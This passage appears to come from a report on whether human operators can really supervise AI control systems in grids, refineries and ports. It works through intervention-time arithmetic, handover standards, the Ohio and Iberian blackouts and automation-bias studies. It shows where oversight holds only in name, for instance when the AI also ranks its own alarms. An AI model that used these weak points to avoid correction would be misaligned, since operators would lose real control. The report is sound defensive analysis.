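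Several of these rules might not apply to the port. The British government can authorise only vehicles intended to travel on roads at least sometimes, so a truck that never leaves a private yard is outside the scheme. If the truck crosses a public road to reach the warehouse, the scheme becomes relevant, and ISO 3691-4 doesn't cover the hazards of that part of the route. Where it applies, the EU's Machinery Regulation would suit the supervisor's equipment better than most of these rules, since it requires a remote stop but not remote steering.

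#### Why the number matters

If the supervisor looks at each of the ten trucks for three seconds in turn, every truck goes unwatched for 27 seconds at a time. At 15 kilometres an hour, a truck travels about 110 metres in that time. Showing all ten views on one screen helps only if the supervisor notices which truck has gone wrong.

The port therefore has to claim either that the trucks are safe without the supervisor or that their safety depends on the supervisor. In the first case, one person for ten trucks may be enough. In the second, the port has to show that one person can watch ten trucks, and one person probably can't if the trucks work among people. The Department for Transport has asked what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support, but hasn't proposed a number. A fixed ratio would be a crude rule because ten trucks that rarely need help are easier to support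 than two that stop every few minutes.

A weakness of the British definition is that it depends on the purpose of the monitoring ("with a view to"), not on whether the person can succeed. The supervisor who cycles through ten screens to prevent collisions keeps the trucks from being autonomous in law, even if every stop command would arrive too late. The trucks are then autonomous in practice, but the supervisor may be the legal driver of all ten. The Law Commission saw that this could be unfair. It proposed a defence for remote drivers where a competent and careful driver in the same position couldn't have avoided the offence, and wanted the organisation to bear most of the responsibility.

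### Could a power grid or refinery use the British definition?

Replacing "vehicle" with "plant" in the definition doesn't work. Under the adapted definition, a refinery would run autonomously if equipment controlled it and nobody was monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. But a refinery nearly always has someone in the control room who would intervene if they saw something wrong. The night-time pressure optimiser would therefore not count as autonomous, however little the operators knew about it.

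The definition works better when applied to one function at a time, as in the record for the grid assistant. The Act already does this for vehicles with its "features". Four parts of the definition would still need fixing.

A standard of "immediate" intervention suits roads, where harm is usually seconds away. An operator who checks a slowly draining reservoir every hour can prevent the harm without being ready to intervene immediately, while a protective relay acts too fast for anyone watching to intervene. "In time to prevent the harm" would suit both cases better than "immediate", although someone would have to work out that time for each function.

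**Control of motion.** The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so a passenger who types in a destination isn't driving. In a refinery, typing in a new pressure resembles both choosing a destination and pressing the accelerator. A definition for refineries would have to specify whether a person who enters a setpoint once a shift controls the process that follows. If a loop adjusts valves every second, it seems more accurate to say that the equipment controls the process, within limits a person has chosen.

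If a driver doesn't respond to a car's transition demand, the car can usually pull over or stop in its lane. A power grid has no equivalent safe stop, because shutting it down causes a blackout. Shutting down a refinery can take hours and creates its own hazards. Ships have a milder version of the problem, because a ship without power drifts. Each function would need its own fallback, and some may not have an adequate one.

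The British safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This comparison is possible because there are millions of drivers and their accidents are common enough to count. But a refinery may be the only one of its design, with no serious accident in twenty years, so its record can't show whether an AI is better or worse than its operators. There is no human standard for functions that people have never performed, such as tripping a power line in a tenth of a second.

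The distinction between monitoring a system and responding to its alarms would apply to infrastructure almost unchanged. Many operators do other work until an alarm sounds. Under the British reasoning, they aren't monitoring, so the company can rely on them only for events that trigger a clear alarm early enough for them to respond, and the plant has to remain safe if they don't. A company that applied this distinction honestly would probably find that nobody was monitoring some of the functions it had described as supervised.

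Britain also made it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight, according to the Department for Transport. American pipeline law seems to have no equivalent, since its control room rule may stop applying to a company that dismisses all its controllers. A similar offence for infrastructure would make it illegal to run a function that depends on a person when no qualified person is on duty, whatever the company calls the function.

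## Checking whether the human supervisor can intervene in time

To check a company's claim that its operators can override an AI system, an assessor can compare two times. The first is the time between a mistake by the AI and the resulting harm. The second is the time an operator needs to notice the mistake, work out what is wrong and correct it. If the second is longer, the AI has autonomous control of the function it is running, even with an attentive operator at the screen.

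### Adding up the minutes

Suppose the utility lets its grid assistant carry out switching plans without approval, and one plan overloads a line. The line can stay overloaded for 15 minutes before the heat makes it sag dangerously low. In drills, operators took 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 6 to diagnose the problem and 4 to move the power onto another route:

$$2 + 6 + 4 = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

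That leaves three minutes to spare, so this is supervised automation.

Now suppose that the plan overloads two lines at once. The operator notices both alarms in the first two minutes but has to deal with them in turn:

$$2 + (6 + 4) + (6 + 4) = 22 \text{ minutes}$$

The operator relieves the first line in time but reaches the second line seven minutes too late. The utility's documents would list both lines as supervised, even though the second is supervised in name only.

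If the two overloads have the same cause, one diagnosis may cover both, but the response still takes 16 minutes in total. The response is also late if the second alarm comes less than seven minutes after the first, because the operator is busy with the first until minute 12 and then needs ten more minutes. A second qualified operator would solve the problem, as would diagnosing each line in two and a half minutes or less. The assistant might make that possible by explaining what went wrong, but the operator would then be relying on the system that had just made the mistake.

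The three spare minutes are also a smaller margin than they seem. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to its inspectors, distinguishes between when a fault creates a need for action and when the operator learns of it. If the utility's software takes four minutes to raise the alarm, the 12 minutes become 16. The guidance also counts the time the plant needs to respond after the operator has acted, and an overloaded line likewise takes time to cool after its load drops.

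Engineers can estimate the time available from a model of the process, and the time needed from task analysis, simulators or watching people work. ONR wants these estimates to be conservative and to include time for operators to finish what they were doing and make sense of a screen full of alarms. It also recommends checking whether a small delay would suddenly make the outcome much worse. An assessor should therefore ask for the slowest drill times as well as the average. If diagnosis takes ten minutes one night instead of the usual six, operators will respond late even to a single alarm.

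If the assistant acts after 60 seconds unless someone cancels, an operator who needs eight minutes to notice and diagnose a problem can't judge the plan before it runs. The assistant is still under supervision if the operator can undo the switching before the line is damaged. If nobody can undo the action, the operator can intervene only during those 60 seconds.

### What an operator's response is worth

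In layers of protection analysis, risk analysts can count an operator who responds to an alarm as one of the safeguards, usually credited with a tenfold reduction in risk. Logerot (2022) points out in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that this credit assumes the response works 90% of the time, and that companies may not do enough to make sure it does.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a risk reduction factor of up to 100. A factor of 100 is hard to defend because it assumes that a person under pressure, perhaps at night, gets the response wrong only once in 100 alarms. A limit of about ten is more sensible, and *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* adds that the operator's response should never be the last line of defence.

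The credit also has to be earned. *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) applies the four usual tests of a protection layer to alarms: it must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. For the overloaded line, an assessor would look for these things:

- an alarm that names the line and calls for a known action
- enough time to complete that action, including on a busy shift
- training and regular drills, with records of how long people took
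- a measurement, an alarm and a means of response that still work when the AI goes wrong

Independence is the condition that an AI system is most likely to break. If the assistant also ranks the alarms, one error could both overload a line and push the warning to the bottom of the list. The tenfold credit is then unjustified, no matter how well trained the operator is.

To see what the credit does to accident frequency, suppose the assistant overloads a line once every two years. If nobody relieves the line in time, an automatic device disconnects it, and that device fails once in 100 demands. With full credit for the operator, the frequency of a live line sagging dangerously low is

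$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 2,000 years. Without the credit it is ten times higher:

| Assumption about the operator | Chance that the operator fails | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0.1 | Once in 2,000 years |
| Full credit, except that one overload in ten is the second of a pair | 0.19 | About once in 1,050 years |
| No credit | 1 | Once in 200 years |

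The middle row follows from the two-alarm calculation. In nine overloads out of ten, the response fails 10% of the time. The remaining overload gets no useful response, so the average failure probability is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. Occasional pairs therefore nearly double the accident frequency, even though the operator's skill is unchanged. If the company tolerates one such accident in 1,500 years, it meets its target in the first row but misses it in the middle row.

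The chance of another overload following within seven minutes would be about one in 150,000 if overloads were independent, but it is often higher because one event can cause several overloads. When a line disconnects, its power flows onto the neighbouring lines and can overload them as well. An AI that controls many lines with one model can also make the same mistake in several places at once. An assessor should therefore work out how many alarms a single fault or bad decision could set off, and time the operators on that number.

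### Automating the first half hour

Nuclear regulators don't let the safety of a new plant depend on quick human reactions if they can avoid it. Under the British principles, safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes, so that no human has to intervene in that time.

ONR's reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and understand little of the situation. The rule requires designers to provide enough automatic protection to get through that period. For example, a cooling system should hold enough water that nobody has to refill it early on. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic study of how long operators need.

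Suppose operators have to start a backup pump within 50 minutes of the first warning. Analysis shows that they would understand the problem after 12 minutes and could start the pump in ten more, so they would probably finish at minute 22. But the safety case normally can't count on any action before minute 30, so it assumes they start then and finish at minute 40, ten minutes before the deadline. If the plant needed the pump by minute 35, the design would fail the test even though the operators would probably have started it in time.

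Other regulators use similar figures but measure them from different moments. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the fault, while ONR counts from when the operator gets the warning. If a fault takes ten minutes to appear on the screens, ONR's rule is stricter by ten minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone must first reach the equipment.

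The overloaded line has a 15-minute limit, so a nuclear inspector would expect a device to relieve it automatically. Applying the 30-minute figure to every power grid and waterworks would be too strict. ONR accepts that the figure may have limited value at facilities with simpler systems and fewer kinds of fault, provided the company justifies the exception. ONR's conditions for existing plants that rely on someone acting sooner transfer better to other industries. Inspectors look for an unmistakable alarm, a simple action set out in the instructions, feedback that it worked, and regular training in making the decision. They also expect the company to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable.

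The British rules also limit what operators may override. An operator can start a safety system early, or step in if it fails, but must not be able to switch it off while it is responding correctly to a real demand. An AI that performed a nuclear safety function would therefore be defective if a human could always override it, although that ability is commonly offered as an assurance.

### NERC's fifteen-minute criterion

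NERC's cyber security standards for the North American grid include a 15-minute limit that companies can easily mistake for a test of human supervision. The standards apply to devices called BES Cyber Assets, where BES stands for "bulk electric system", the high-voltage grid. Under the definition in the Federal Register (2013), a device qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid's equipment or systems "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". The 15 minutes start when the device does the wrong thing or fails to act, so if an attacker alters a controller on Monday and it opens the wrong breaker on Friday, they start on Friday.

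The criterion measures how fast a device can do harm, not whether anyone could prevent it. A computer that could damage a line after 14 minutes meets the criterion, but an operator who needs 12 minutes to intervene can still supervise it. A model that produces tomorrow's generating schedule probably doesn't meet it, because a bad schedule does its damage hours later. If nobody reviews the schedule, the model still controls the generators without supervision. Assessors can use the criterion to decide which devices' timings to check first, but a device's failure to meet it doesn't show that people have enough time to intervene.

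NERC found that people confused "control" with "authority" when deciding whether a site counted as a control centre. The federal energy regulator's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (FERC, 2026) approved a definition under which a company that owns transmission lines has a control centre if it has the *capability* to control equipment at two or more locations through SCADA, whether or not it normally uses that capability. An assessor deciding who is in control applies the same principle by listing everything the AI's login permits.

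The new definition should take effect with a wider revision of NERC's terms for virtual machines and shared computers. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the revision's effective date as 1 April 2028. Until then, a utility that runs an AI model on shared servers has to use definitions written mainly for separate physical devices.

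### An hour in Ohio and 24 seconds in Spain

Supervision failed in different ways in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. In 2003, operators in Ohio had time to intervene but lacked information. In 2025, the final collapse in Spain and Portugal happened too quickly for better information to have helped the operators.

FirstEnergy was the utility at the centre of the 2003 blackout. According to BTW Media's account of the official chronology, FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. At 15:05:41 the utility lost a 345-kilovolt line that had touched a tree, and more lines followed. The uncontrollable part of the cascade began at 16:05:57, when the relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped.

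That left just over an hour between the first of these line failures and the point of no return, five times as long as the operator in the example needs for one line. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported investigators' finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, but the company didn't recognise or understand how its grid was deteriorating. The problem was in the first term of the time calculation, the time needed to notice that something is wrong. When an alarm system fails, operators may see exactly what they would see if the grid were healthy, and they can't diagnose a problem they never notice, however much time they have.

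NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to intervene, but someone would still have had to be willing to cut off customers in Cleveland to protect everyone else. An assessor should check that the operators have permission to take the drastic step their role might require, and that they would know if their alarms stopped working. A regular test signal is one way to let them know. If it fails to appear, the operators know they can no longer treat a lack of alarms as a sign that the system is safe.

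In the blackout in Spain and Portugal, only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the loss of Spain's lines to France and Morocco. According to Digital Substation, the whole cascade took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the electricity the two countries were using. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

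The operator in the example would have spent those 90 seconds noticing the first alarm. The problem would also have been unusually hard to diagnose. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the blackout as the first in continental Europe's grid in which generators disconnected one after another while voltage rose, so few operators can have practised for one. Even a very quick operator with a perfect alarm would probably have achieved little once the cascade began.

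The two blackouts call for different remedies. More reliable alarms, training and clear authority to disconnect customers could have saved the grid in Ohio. In Spain, the equipment had to act by itself, or people had to act before the cascade began, for instance by connecting more shunt reactors. Requiring an operator to approve each reactor connection would have slowed the response. For functions this fast, people can supervise an AI only in advance, by deciding what it may do, how much reserve to keep and when to take it out of service.

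### Handing control from the AI to a person

After the operator decides to take control, the handover takes time and can fail. The calculation so far does not account for this. The international technical specification on this subject is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

It sets two conditions for an AI system to be controllable. The system must show its state to its controller, and it must carry out the controller's instructions. The first condition was not met for FirstEnergy's operators, because their screens no longer showed what the grid was doing. The second is not met when an operator can watch an AI make a mistake but has no command that it will obey.

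Under the specification, a handover has two matching steps. One controller releases a set of "control points", such as switches or software functions, and the other takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. If the AI releases the breakers before the operator takes them over, nobody controls them in the meantime, and if the operator starts to act before the AI releases them, the two may send conflicting commands. The operator also needs to take over the right points. Taking over the breakers may be useless if the remedy is to lower the output of a generator that the AI still controls.

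ISO/IEC notes that transferring control is not the same as applying it, so the handover time has to be added to the operator's 12 minutes. On the overloaded line, a two-minute handover leaves one minute to spare, and a four-minute one makes the response late. If the system fails to change state when told to, it may have to return to its earlier state and try again, which takes longer still.

The specification's general account of a handover doesn't give a time limit in seconds. It says that the transfer ideally happens within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption to both sides. The original proposal, in BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, was slightly firmer, saying that a handover *should* be easily executable within such limits. Leaving out a number makes sense in a document that covers uses from credit scoring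 to factories, but it means that a vendor can't show a handover is fast enough just by citing the specification. The vendor has to compare the measured handover time with the time the particular process allows.

Other parts of the specification help an assessor find weak handovers:

- A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out workable instructions, for example because communications have failed. If the AI runs in a vendor's cloud, the operator's stop command may never reach it, so the plant needs a local way to reject the AI's commands.
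- Uncertain states count as unsafe. If nobody can tell whether the AI has released a valve, the operator should assume that it hasn't.
- Developers can't list every state of a deep-learning system in advance. A handover that worked in every planned test may still fail in a situation nobody identified.
- The "controller", like the "external agent" in ISO/IEC's grades of automation, may be software, so conformity with the specification doesn't prove that a human can take over.

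The specification also covers testing. The most informative test is an unannounced handover on a simulator while the operator is busy with something else, because a test that starts with the operator ready at the controls leaves out most of the 12 minutes.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stop button is the simplest form of human control, and for some machines it is enough. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who might be credited with responding well within the 30 minutes. The driver is already engaged in the task, only a few things can go wrong, all of them obvious, and the right response is always to stop.

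Most large processes aren't like that. When an operator presses "stop" on an AI that is filling a petrol tank from a ship, the button could do any of these things:

| What "stop" does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Ends the AI's commands and leaves the valve where it is | The tank keeps filling and may overflow |
| Closes the valve at once | The tank is safe, but pressure may surge in the pipe from the ship |
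| Returns the valve to an ordinary controller | Filling continues safely, if that controller works and has the right setpoint |
| Gives the valve to the operator | Safe if the operator is ready to control it by hand |

All four stop the AI, but only the last two leave something controlling the valve. An assessor needs to know which of the four the button does, and whether the operators believe it does something else.

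The time calculation also applies to the fallback. Suppose an AI cools a chemical reactor that overheats after three minutes without proper cooling, and the backup controller needs five minutes to settle. Switching off the AI would then cause the reactor to overheat. ISO/IEC's specification allows for such an unstable period, while a system and its surroundings adjust to a change of state. Switching off the AI could be safe if the backup controller ran continuously alongside it, ready to take over at once. If the fallback is a person, they also need enough recent practice to run the process by hand.

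In Ohio, stopping the equipment would not have helped. Someone needed to disconnect part of the Cleveland area while keeping the rest of the grid running, which required knowing which part to disconnect. If an AI had been managing that grid, just switching off the AI would have left the lines as overloaded as before, and the operators would have had to work out the remedy themselves.

Stopping an AI system also can't undo what it has already done. ISO/IEC's specification warns that some changes to a system's surroundings are permanent, and advises particular care with AI in material processing and manufacturing. If an AI has mixed the wrong chemicals, the stop button can prevent the next batch but can't fix the one already in the vessel. For actions that can't be undone, the useful control is a check before the AI acts, such as a limit in an independent controller or, if the process can wait,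 a person's approval.

A single button may also switch off too much. If one AI product both saves energy and closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, an operator who loses patience with the energy saving could also disable the pressure protection just when the plant needs it. The British nuclear rules prevent operators from disabling a safety system that is responding correctly, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. A company could satisfy both principles by giving the two functions separate controls. The operator could then turn off the energy saving at any time, while the pressure protection kept running until it was no longer needed.

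## Testing whether the human supervisor really decides

An operator who has twelve minutes to reject a bad switching plan may still approve it in three seconds. Operators need enough time to make a real decision, but only evidence about their behaviour can show whether they make one. Psychologists have looked for this evidence since the 1990s, mostly in simulators, and call the main problem automation bias.

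The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the grid assistant proposes a plan that will overload a transformer, and the operator approves it even though the transformer's load is on the next screen. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, the assistant misses an overheating line, and the operator misses it too, having stopped scanning the readings. Requiring approval for every action gives some protection against wrong advice but none against missed problems, because the assistant proposes nothing for the operator to review.

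### An aid that helped on average

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. Half the students had the computer aid. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid missed six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

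Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the gauges in front of them were correct. On average, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so their errors can't be explained by overestimating its reliability.

The published paper's conclusion that the unaided students did better holds only for the 12 events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided students 83.7. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid therefore made things worse overall if a mistake on one of those 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on an ordinary event. In a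 control room, the events an aid gets wrong will often be the unusual ones, so the ratio could be far higher.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. The same pilots later said in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. An assessor who only interviews operators will therefore learn how they believe they check the AI, which may differ from how they actually check it.

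### Checking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task closer to control-room work. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated space capsule's life-support system, which kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits and occasionally broke down. The students trained for several hours and passed a test on the possible faults. One group then worked without an aid. A second had an aid that only diagnosed each fault, a third had one that also listed the repairs, and a fourth had one that did both and carried out the repairs once the student confirmed.

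After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, with rates from 36% to 50% across the three groups. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The aided groups didn't differ significantly, so having to plan and carry out the repair by hand gave no measurable protection against this error. Companies that rely on operators to retype the AI's setpoints therefore can't assume that the operators are checking them.

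Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the experimenters knew which ones each student had opened. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the students decided whether to accept a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked them what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of these had skipped part of the check, four had opened all the readings but couldn't report them correctly, and only one had noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. A log showing that an operator opened every relevant screen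 before approving a plan therefore doesn't prove that the operator registered what was on them.

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in a 2010 review that most automation bias is a problem of attention. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, the bias comes from a complex interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. If so, nobody can apply a typical rate of missed errors to a particular plant. In two earlier studies by Manzey's group with a similar task, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis was 21% in one and 75% in the other.

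More automation can also make it harder to recover when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation ("DOA"). With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as everything functioned. When the automation failed, they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of what the system was doing. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest where the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action, roughly the difference between a screen that shows "line 4 is overloaded" and one that shows "open breaker 7".

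### How far the results apply to control rooms

Most of these participants were students. They had used the aid for hours, whereas an operator may use one for years, and no real plant depended on them. Manzey and colleagues note that their experiments may understate the loss of manual skill for this reason. The errors could be more or less common in a real plant, because operators know their process far better than students do but have also seen the aid be right thousands of times.

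Jamieson and Skraaning tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear crews using a full-scale simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they report that the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and that the predicted drop in performance after a failure didn't appear.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this study, a computerised system for following procedures, never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and it isn't surprising if a working aid helps a crew deal with a broken valve. They also object that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues are defending their own model, but their main objection is right. The nuclear study is good evidence that automation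 doesn't have to dull a professional crew, but neither side's data show whether a crew would notice a mistake by the automation itself.

Other researchers have tested whether findings from students apply to professionals. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., used expert participants in a realistic simulation of a complex control task and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The NRC ran experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The NRC's approach is a sensible compromise because licensed crews are scarce and expensive to test.

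Research on AI in other fields suggests that expertise helps but isn't enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks that fit their own work, while many of the other nine used paid online workers to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that participants from the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public.

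A bad recommendation can mislead even people with decades of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. These figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, an unusually high rate.

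#### Current AI

Automation bias persists with newer systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

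Direct evidence from control rooms is much harder to find. The power industry has few AI decision tools to study, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes their use in grid control rooms as in its infancy. One of the first, GridOptions, offers operators several plans for relieving congested lines. Choosing between plans may prompt more thought than pressing an "approve" button, although an operator could always pick the top one.

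In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some of them had an AI panel that predicted failures, gave the likely cause and suggested exact control settings. The AI support appeared to reduce perceived workload and improve awareness of the situation. But the experimenters treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and measured performance by how far a person's action differed from them, so a participant who copied the AI perfectly would have got the best possible score. This method can reasonably test whether good advice helps, but it can't show whether anyone would have caught bad advice.

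Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI models diagnose plant conditions well but that researchers have said little about how to present the results to operators. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether operators would trust a language model even when it fails, and whether human oversight is possible without human insight. Bye treats both as open research questions. If a vendor claims that "the operator will catch it," the vendor or the utility will therefore have to test that claim.

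### When people reject good advice

People also ignore aids that are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that people rely on AI too little more often than too much, though this varied a lot with context. False alarms are a frequent cause. An operator who has responded to six warnings by driving out to inspect pumps that turned out to be healthy may well ignore the seventh.

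This can make the team perform worse than the machine alone. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a study of time pressure that shares its main title with Manzey's 2012 paper, found that people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself. In Manzey's own experiment, students with an aid were faster and got nearly 100% of the ordinary faults right, compared with 91% for students without one. An aided team can do clearly better than an unaided one and still not use some of the aid's good advice.

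An assessor therefore shouldn't treat rejections as a sign of healthy independence, because the number of rejections doesn't show whether they were justified. If the refinery's operators overrule an optimiser every night because they dislike running near the limit, they may be right about the risk, or they may be costing the company money for nothing.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The obvious remedies have done poorly. In a second experiment described in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the same flight task alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Telling students during training that they *must* verify the instructions didn't help significantly either.

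Explaining automation bias to the students helped somewhat. Those who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the awareness required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a vague recognition of human fallibility. These results suggest that such awareness would not prevent most of the errors.

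A general warning that the AI can be wrong may help even less at the moment of decision. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images, some with help from an AI that was wrong about one type. On those images, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time and people who hadn't 35%, compared with 4% for those without AI. In a later phase the gap was wider, with error rates of 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who hadn't. The warning seems to have done more to keep people from learning to repeat the AI's mistake than to help them catch it.

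Letting people experience a failure works better. In Manzey's second experiment, half the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. At the end, 4.5% of them followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The first group's trust in the aid dropped and then slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. The experiment lasted hours, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a year of correct advice. Still, a utility could easily include a few wrong recommendations in each operator's simulator training.

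Mosier and her colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people more careful, or careful people may feel more responsible. Either way, having operators sign a form that says "the operator remains responsible" probably won't change what they do.

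Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the operator has to do the whole job first, which removes much of the reason for having an AI. This approach might suit tomorrow's switching schedule, which an operator can draft in the afternoon and then compare with the assistant's, but there isn't time to make two plans when an overloaded line will sag in 15 minutes.

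According to the same summary, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "I recommend opening breaker 7 because this will restore safe operation" sounds reassuring but gives the operator nothing to check. If the system instead says "This brings line 4 down to 370 megawatts and transformer 2 up to 91% of its limit", the operator can compare those figures with their own instruments. The effort of checking also mattered in Manzey's first experiment, where students made 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults but 91% for the most complicated ones.

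Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that companies tend to respond to apparent over-reliance with training and new procedures, which don't address all of its causes. If an operator approves bad plans because the transformer readings are four screens away, moving the readings is a better remedy than training or a new procedure.

### Why the acceptance rate proves nothing

Many companies could measure how often operators accept the AI's recommendations, because the software logs every approval. Suppose the grid assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, of which 30 are wrong. The operator rejects ten, and six of those were wrong:

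| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 966 | 4 | 970 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is

$$\frac{990}{1000} = 99\%$$

but the share of errors caught is only

$$\frac{6}{30} = 20\%$$

An operator with a 99% acceptance rate could be catching all of the assistant's mistakes, some of them or none. The rate would be the same if the assistant had made only ten mistakes and the operator had caught them all, or if the operator had rejected ten good recommendations and approved all 30 bad ones.

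A lower acceptance rate wouldn't prove anything either. An operator who rejected 200 recommendations at random would have an acceptance rate of 80% and would look much more independent. On average, this operator would also catch six of the 30 errors, but would reject 194 good recommendations.

The operator in the table exercises some judgement, since ten random rejections would catch 0.3 errors on average and this operator caught six. But the operator uses that judgement too rarely to stop most of the errors. The net contribution is also small. Without the operator, 30 bad plans would have gone through. With the operator, 24 went through and the grid lost four good ones. If losing a good plan did as much harm as carrying out a bad one, supervision would have reduced the number of poor outcomes from 30 to 28. In practice a bad plan is usually worse, so the operator is more valuable than this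 comparison suggests.

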